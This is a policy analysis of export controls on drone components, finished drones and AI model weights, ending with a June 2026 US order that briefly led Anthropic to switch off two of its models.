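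They found no evidence that the manufacturers had shipped these parts directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known that the parts would end up in weapons. The parts were usually diverted later, at a distributor. Supply routes also changed quickly. For example, the European purchases of KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite navigation equipment, stopped right after the invasion, while its trade with a company in China grew sharply. Many other supply chains ran through Hong Kong, where someone can set up a company without living there or renting an office.

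Conflict Armament Research found no direct evidence that Russia was taking chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators to repair its weapons. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made that claim in 2022, and CSIS still repeats a version of it. Russia would have little need to salvage chips if it could order new ones from a distributor. In one case, the investigators found a voltage converter in a Shahed drone that Ukraine recovered in April 2023, about three months after a China-based company made the part.

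When the investigators traced hundreds of supply chains for different products, many led back to a handful of large distributors. This finding is more encouraging for anyone trying to control the trade, because a government can supervise a few big companies much more easily than thousands of small buyers.

### The list of priority goods

Older export control lists cover few parts like these. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement, applies to long-range missiles and their specialised components, and very few parts in a Shahed meet its thresholds. In 2022 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan therefore drew up a Common High Priority List of ordinary goods that Russia wants for its weapons. The February 2024 version has 50 customs categories, with certain integrated circuits at the top.

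This list identifies goods that exporters should check more carefully. It does not itself ban anything, since other laws already cover the goods. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the list covers most of the right components, after comparing it with the parts from three kinds of weapon, including the Shahed, and finding that fewer than 10% were missing from it.

In the second half of the study, Hayes calls the list poorly targeted. Both judgements can be right, because a list can cover nearly every part that Russia wants and also many harmless shipments. A company that sells a few dollars' worth of chips to each of a thousand customers can't afford to investigate them all. Hayes also thinks it is too early to judge how well the list works, and that its greatest weakness is that factories in countries outside the coalition make many of the simpler items.

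Western controls seem to have changed the parts used in at least one expensive weapon. In a Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, Russian companies had made 29% of the components dated 2021 but 94% of those dated 2024. This is only one missile, and Russia may have wanted to replace foreign parts anyway. But the change is consistent with the idea that a country can switch to its own chips for a missile it makes in small numbers, perhaps at greater cost, while still importing cheap parts for drones it makes by the thousand.

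AI hardware travels the same way. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin module from the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia sells Jetson modules for robots, cameras and other machines that need to run AI models without a connection to a data centre. It had stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but it faced much the same problem as DJI with a Mavic in a Warsaw shop. A Chinese company can buy the module, build it into its own product and sell that to a trader, and each sale can look ordinary.

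Hayes wants governments to rely less on lists and more on end-use rules. He proposes a control that would cover any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew about a forbidden use, had been warned of it, or had reason to suspect it. The last condition matters most because a rule based only on knowledge makes it safer for a distributor never to ask why a new company in Hong Kong wants 10,000 identical chips, whereas under his rule failing to ask could be risky. His proposal would improve on both the current British rules and DJI's contracts, but it would not apply to the Chinese maker of that voltage converter, whose government has not joined the coalition.

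### The American rule of August 2026

The United States has instead loosened its controls on finished drones. On 13 August 2026 it removed national security controls from most drones that can fly for less than three hours. The old threshold was 30 minutes, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The rule also dropped the test of how well a drone copes with wind.

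The main reason for loosening the controls was foreign availability. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) summarises the argument that drones meeting the old thresholds are sold all over the world, so refusing to export American ones no longer keeps them from anybody. This is hard to dispute for short flights, since a foreign army that can't get a Skydio drone can easily get a Mavic.

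Foreign availability is a less obvious reason to loosen controls on drones that fly for nearly three hours. In January 2026, an interim version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) cited "broad foreign availability" only for drones with an endurance of less than one hour. Seven months later, the final rule raised the limit to three hours. A drone that cruises at 90 km/h for almost three hours can cover nearly 270 km, far more than a Mavic can. The rule keeps stricter controls on drones with a range of 300 km or more, but many useful military flights are shorter than that.

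The rule's other stated aim was to help American drone makers, and it carries out a presidential order on "American drone dominance". Foreign availability is a convenient argument for an industry that wants to export more, but it can still be sound.

Under the rule, exporters still need a licence to send these drones to Russia, Belarus, Iran and a few other places. If they sell to China or five other countries, including Cambodia and Venezuela, they must make sure the buyer is not military. WSGR notes that this check now applies to some drones it did not cover before. Drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors also remain under national security controls. Steptoe (2026), another law firm, quotes the government's worry that adversaries could buy cheap drones just to remove the sensitive equipment.

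Under the rule, a drone may also face much tighter controls if its manufacturer adds even one feature for a military customer that it would not include for civilians. This test addresses arming more directly than any limit on endurance does, but it covers only changes the manufacturer makes, not those a soldier makes later.

Drone companies will have fewer licences to apply for, so they will have to do more of the checking themselves. WSGR advises them to review how they screen customers and to consider asking for signed statements about end use. A distributor's signature did not stop DJI's products from reaching Russia, but a false statement to an American exporter can at least lead to prosecution.

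### Controls on model weights

AI models are harder to fit into this system because they don't pass through customs. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also placed model weights on the export control list for the first time.

A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights it had not published) if training the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. There were exceptions for close allies. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold, to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time.

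Published weights were exempt, whatever their size. US export law generally does not cover information that anyone can obtain, and the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could therefore have posted its weights online without a licence, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them, but would have needed a licence to send them privately to one customer in Brazil.

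There is a reasonable case for exempting published weights, since a licence for a file that thousands of people have already copied would be pointless. The rule also left out closed models that were no better than the best open ones, even if they exceeded the threshold, on the same principle of foreign availability. But the rule could not settle the debate over releasing weights, because it left that decision to the companies and controlled only those that had already chosen to keep their weights private.

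In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### The order of June 2026

Thirteen months later the same administration applied export law to AI models far more aggressively. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier.

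This type of letter lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company without first writing a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export the models or give any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

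Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It said it had to do this to ensure compliance, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). An email address and a bank card don't reveal a customer's citizenship, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check citizenship.

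The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. In it, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The two letters were 18 days apart, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

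The order could work because both models were hosted, so customers had no copy of the weights to keep using. Anthropic is an American company, so the government could send it one letter without tracking down users. SpaceX had the same kind of power over Russia's Starlink terminals, but it needed a whitelist to distinguish friendly users from enemy ones. Anthropic had no such list and cut off all users.

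That made the order both more effective and more damaging than its wording required. Anthropic did not offer its models in Russia or China, so any intelligence officer from those countries who used them was presumably doing so under a false identity, and a nationality check might well have missed him. Switching the models off would have stopped him, but it also cut off every American hospital, school and software company that used them. The government has published no evidence that a foreign military was using either model, so we can't tell whether the 18-day shutdown prevented anything.

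The legal basis is also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question doesn't receive its weights. If the government can treat every answer as an export, it can decide who may use any American-hosted model. A company that has to obey the same day has little time to challenge such a decision in court. The government claimed this power over other users in June, a few months after the Pentagon had argued that a private company should not decide how the government uses AI.

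The same letter would have done little to restrict an open-weight model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on the day of release, people would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter.
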